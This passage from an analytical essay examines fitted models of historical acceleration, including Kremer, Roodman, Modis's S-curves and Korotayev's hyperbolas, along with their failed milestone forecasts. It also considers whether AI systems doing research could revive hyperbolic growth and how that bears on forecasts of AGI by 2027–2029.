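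Much of the problem is the population data. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE go back to one speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. The archaeological series he considers best grounded count weakly against the hypothesis. He adds that Kremer's model probably exaggerates how much innovation drove growth before modern times.

Paul Christiano, replying in the comments, accepted provisionally that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to reveal a trend. He did not think this favoured a jump over steady acceleration, because discarding the figures removes some of the evidence both for and against steady acceleration. He argued that a model with separate exponential phases should have to fit much better than one continuous curve to be preferred, since it has more adjustable numbers, and he thought it fitted the period since 1500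 badly. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls accelerating growth a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the past.

Garfinkel and Christiano come close to agreeing that nobody can measure how growth changed before 1500. If that is true, population cannot corroborate the older human milestones, which damages Korotayev's case whichever of the two writers is right about the Industrial Revolution.

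Roodman tested his own accelerating model by fitting it to the data up to a given date and comparing its projections with later figures. World output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulated histories, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. He takes this as a strong sign that the nineteenth century broke with the earlier trend. By contrast, the four figures since 1990 show slower and steadier growth than the model projects from earlier data.

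## Whether growth is slowing down, and what AI changes

Modis fits his milestones with an S-curve instead of a hyperbola. The curve is steepest at present, so he expects milestones to start becoming less frequent soon. He first published this forecast in 2002, when the latest milestone was the internet, and the arrival of capable AI has since tested it.

### An S-curve through the same milestones

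Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, defines the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumes that all major milestones are equally important, which gives

ΔC = I / ΔT

where ΔC is the added complexity, I is a constant and ΔT is the wait for the next milestone. Apart from the constant, this is the macrodevelopment rate under another name. The horizontal axis is different, however. Modis plots ΔC against the number of the milestone (first, second, third) and not against its date. He fits the points with the slope of a logistic curve, which has the shape of a bell.

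On that axis a hyperbola looks exponential. If each wait between milestones is shorter than the last by a constant factor, ΔC grows by that factor at each milestone, and the dates converge on a singularity. The left side of Modis's bell rises by a factor of about 2.2 per milestone. A hyperbola whose waits shrink by a factor of 2.2 has a constant C of 2.2/1.2, or 1.83, close to the 1.886 that Korotayev found for the Panov list. Modis himself says his curve is purely exponential until the Renaissance. He and Korotayev therefore describe almost all of the past in the same way, and they disagree about the shape of the last 500 years.

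In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) uses an image from the physicist Sean Carroll to explain why complexity would eventually fall. Cream resting on coffee is easy to describe, and so is the uniform mixture at the end, but the swirls in between are complex. Modis concedes that the underlying relation between complexity and entropy does not hold rigorously in all cases. The image also does not show when a decline would begin, since a society might still be near the start of the stirring.

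### The record of the forecasts

In January 2020, Modis compared his forecast with events since the internet, which he dates to 1995 (*Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, 2020). An exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he saw none. The logistic trend put the next milestone near 2033 and another around 2078.

The exponential dates leave waits of 13, 7 and 3 years, so they run out around 2021. What failed was in effect a hyperbola with an early singularity date. Korotayev's equation has a later one, but anyone who extends it literally from 1995 also gets several milestones by now:

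| Curve | Milestones expected after the internet |
|---|---|
| Exponential in milestone number | 2008, 2015, 2018 |
| Korotayev's hyperbola, extended literally | 2012, 2020, 2024, 2027 |
| Logistic, before Modis counted AI | 2033, 2078 |
| Logistic, with AI counted in 2023 | 2050–2052, 2085–2092 |

Whether anything important happened around 2008 depends on who compiles the list of milestones. Modis recalls an acquaintance telling him to add Facebook because it was as important as the internet, and he doubted that Thomas Edison would have agreed. Yet the fourteenth milestone in Modis's 2026 table is "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media", dated 2023. Social media were already spreading quickly around 2008, so a compiler who gave them their own entry would have found that the exponential curve fit rather better.

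The 2025 list starts with the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago and condenses 128 suggested events into 14 milestones. Modis kept three of his old sets, including one from Paul Boyer whose independence he had questioned. ChatGPT supplied another 25 events, which he checked and edited. He also wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates, but only a handful of outside scientists contributed, each with one or two additions.

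Modis deserves some credit for naming AI as a candidate for the 2033 milestone. But he now dates it to 2023, and ten years is a large error in a forecast wait of 38 years, in the direction of faster change. He regards the new results as largely compatible with the old ones, although the refit moved the peak of the curve from the internet to slightly after it. Counting AI in 2023 therefore revises the forecast, and it is also a judgement made very soon after the event. Modis thinks people recognized the importance of AI instantly, but Connelly and his colleagues found that such contemporary judgements are unreliable.

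The waits between the last six milestones in the 2026 table are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. If each wait had been shorter than the previous one by a steady factor of 2.2, the last four would have been about 130, 59, 27 and 12 years. The last two are clearly longer, which supports the view that history has dropped below the hyperbola. But no wait is longer than the one before it. The fitted peak lies at milestone 13.7, after all 13 points that Modis could measure, so the decline is only an extrapolation. AI itself has no value yet, because its ΔT remains unknown until the next milestone arrives.

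It also depends on the assumption that the milestones are equally important. If AI mattered twice as much as the printing press, the same wait would imply twice as much added complexity, and the curve would still be climbing steeply. In 2025 Modis concluded that complexity had passed its peak and would soon decrease. A year later, using the same 14 milestones, Modis called it "an open question" whether the acceleration would continue, level off or reverse, which is closer to what the data can support.

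### How far Korotayev agrees

Korotayev and Modis largely agree about the present. Korotayev cites Modis's peak around 2000 and Grinchenko's date of 1981 in support of his own reading, which puts the turning point at 1973. Until about then, world population had followed the curve C/(t* − t) and world GDP the steeper curve C/(t* − t)², but both then began to fall below these curves. Since population did so several decades before the date in its equation, he infers that the milestones have also slowed ahead of theirs, and he sees "all grounds to maintain" that their deceleration has already begun. On this reading, the singularity date roughly marks the period in which one pattern of growth replaces another.

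The milestone lists cannot confirm this, because the last rate on each covers 1950 to the 1990s and still lies fairly close to the hyperbola. Korotayev relies instead on the population data and on studies of slowing innovation and economic growth, such as Robert Gordon's work on the United States. All the studies he cites appeared by 2018, before the current AI systems.

The word "slowdown" is also ambiguous. Hyperbolic growth requires the percentage growth rate to keep rising, so a population that grows by a constant 2 per cent a year falls below the curve even though it adds more people every year. World population left the hyperbola in the early 1970s, but in Modis's logistic fit the yearly increase did not peak until 1997. The later date is the inflection point in the strict sense. Korotayev has good evidence that hyperbolic growth of population and GDP has ended, but this does not establish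 the stronger claim that the pace of change as a whole is now falling.

Korotayev differs more sharply from Kurzweil and from Akop Nazaretyan, a Russian scholar of Big History, over what comes after the singularity date. Nazaretyan expected the curve to turn vertical around the middle of this century, the intervals between great transitions to vanish, and a transformation deeper than agriculture or the modern revolution to follow. Korotayev replies that this claim rests on Panov's calculation, which gave a date of 2004, and that Panov soon afterwards began studying the slowdown of scientific and technological growth.

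### What his co-authors expect

LePoire, who edited the 2020 book with Korotayev, also uses S-curves, but he stresses how much may still lie ahead. In a passage that Korotayev quotes, he writes that at the inflection point of a learning curve "only half of the discoveries have been made". He counts three major phases so far (life, humans and technological civilization), and a symmetrical curve would allow three more. The next might combine advanced biotechnology with computers. He attributes the slowdown to costlier energy, limited natural resources, fewer fundamental discoveries in physics and the expense of maintaining the environment. AI might ease some of these constraints, especially the shortage of new discoveries in physics, but it also needs a great deal of energy.

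Leonid Grinin, another long-standing co-author, starts from changes in how people produce things. In *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022) use a theory of production revolutions to measure the speed of technological progress through history. Korotayev discusses a further joint study, which puts the "technological singularity" in 2106, in an interview with IQ.HSE, a website of his university. There, too, he says the world is slowing down and will continue to do so, but 2106 is almost 80 years after the dates he obtained from the milestones.

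### Finding the middle of an S-curve

The midpoint of an S-curve is very hard to locate before the curve reaches it. In logistic growth, the percentage growth rate is k(1 − y/K), where y is the present size and K is the ceiling. Suppose one quantity has a ceiling ten times its present size and another a ceiling a hundred times its present size, with the same k. The first will level off much sooner, but today it grows only about 9 per cent more slowly than the second, a gap that ordinary noise can easily hide.

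In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the American blogger Scott Alexander collects failed predictions that a trend would level off ("sigmoid" is another word for an S-curve). Forecasters repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to level off, but it didn't. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would stabilize in countries where they continued to fall. His main example comes from METR, a research organization that measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete by how long they take a human. In early 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's data and forecast a levelling off, but the next model's results soon contradicted the forecast.

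METR's data have also prompted the opposite dispute, over whether the points follow a hyperbola. They might if AI helps to build better AI, because each doubling of task length could then take less time than the one before. If the first doubling took six months and each later one were 10 per cent shorter than the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into five years. But a short series that rises slightly faster than an exponential can suggest such a curve by chance, and the singularity date comes from the choice of formula. The same objection applies to Korotayev's lists.

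Alexander recommends Lindy's Law for trends whose causes are unknown. Under this rule of thumb, a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least r more years is T/(T + r). He dates the current era of AI to 2019, which makes T seven years, so the chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22 per cent.

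Korotayev has a partial answer, because the rule cannot apply to hyperbolic growth, which has to end before its singularity date. Predicting that end is therefore not the kind of guess that Alexander mocks. But growth can then become exponential and continue indefinitely, and nothing in the equation requires an S-curve. Alexander also chose guesses that failed as his examples. The airspeed records in his own chart did level off, after three or four generations of engines had each reached their limit, and population growth also slowed.

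### Inventors that are not people

Alexander (2019), in *1960*, had earlier offered an explanation of why the acceleration stopped and how it might resume. In the old feedback loop, described by Kremer, better technology supported more people, who produced more inventions. When families in richer countries began to have fewer children, more wealth no longer led to more inventors. AI might restore the loop, because money could buy computers that do the work of researchers.

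A simple model shows what is at stake. Let A be the level of technology and R the number of researchers, human or artificial, and suppose that

dA/dt = kRA

If R is constant, A grows exponentially. If better technology funds proportionally more researchers, R rises in step with A and growth is hyperbolic again, as in Kremer's account of population. The new singularity date would depend on how much it costs to do research with computers, and would have no connection with 2027 or 2029. The model leaves out the possibility that discoveries become harder to make, which could weaken the feedback enough to remove the singularity.

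This challenges Korotayev more directly than disagreements about dates do. He expects the slowdown to last "in the long term", and his best evidence is that population growth has slowed. Modis also relies on population, since his complexity curve follows the yearly increase in population with a lag of about 25 years, roughly the time a newborn needs to become productive. Neither argument applies if the number of researchers no longer depends on births.

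The Russian economist Rostislav Kapeliushnikov doubts that such a world is close. In *Artificial intelligence and the problem of siguilarity in economics* (2025), he points to "Baumol's cost disease", in which the sectors whose productivity rises fastest make up a shrinking share of GDP. If software becomes almost free, people spend less of their income on it, and overall growth depends more on work that machines have not sped up, such as nursing. He adds that if a singularity were near, its first signs would already be visible in economic statistics.

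### How a new acceleration would show

If AI took over part of the research at an AI company, the remaining work would limit how much progress sped up. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, a project would still take three quarters of the old time, so research would go only a third faster.

If discoveries become harder to make, AI's help may only keep progress on its earlier trend, in which case there would be feedback but not yet acceleration. According to Alexander, forecasters who model AI development in detail think that companies can keep scaling up their systems at the current rate for another few years. They leave open whether AI's work on its own improvement will then speed up the pace.

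Kapeliushnikov concludes that explosive growth in the wider economy, if it ever comes, will not come soon. But economic statistics can lag, because a laboratory can speed up its research well before hospitals and builders change how they work. Ordinary productivity figures are therefore stronger evidence against an explosion already under way than against one starting in a few years.

None of this shows that the long slowdown has ended, but AI systems that do research could end it. Korotayev did not consider that possibility in his 2018 paper.

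### AGI by 2029

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is known for a scenario called "AI 2027", in which AI overtakes the best human AI researchers in 2027, the same year as in Korotayev's fit to the Panov list. The scenario is based on trends in computing power and AI capabilities, not on the spacing of past milestones such as the emergence of apes, empires and steam engines. It also describes change speeding up, so the shared year does not support Korotayev's method or his conclusion.

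In *The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity* (2025), a Russian article, Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev consider it almost certain that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning human-level AI, will appear by 2027–2029, because those years coincide with the singularity dates calculated from evolution. They expect a fundamental change in how humanity evolves, followed by 15 to 20 years in which its future could branch in different directions. They believe a symbiosis of people and AI would lead humanity onto a progressive branch.

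The inference is weak, because the singularity dates shift by decades depending on the fitting method and the equations contain no information about computers. It is also hard to reconcile with Korotayev's earlier position. In 2018 he asked whether a singularity around 2029 was a reason to expect the next great threshold of Big History at about that time, and answered, "I do not think so." He republished that analysis in 2025, the year of the AGI article, without changing its conclusion about a slowdown.

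The 2018 conclusion and the 2025 forecast could both be right if AGI changed the direction of history without speeding it up. But human-level AI would also supply a new population of inventors, and the shortage of new inventors is the best available explanation of why hyperbolic growth ended. If the forecast came true, it would therefore remove one of the main reasons for believing the 2018 conclusion.
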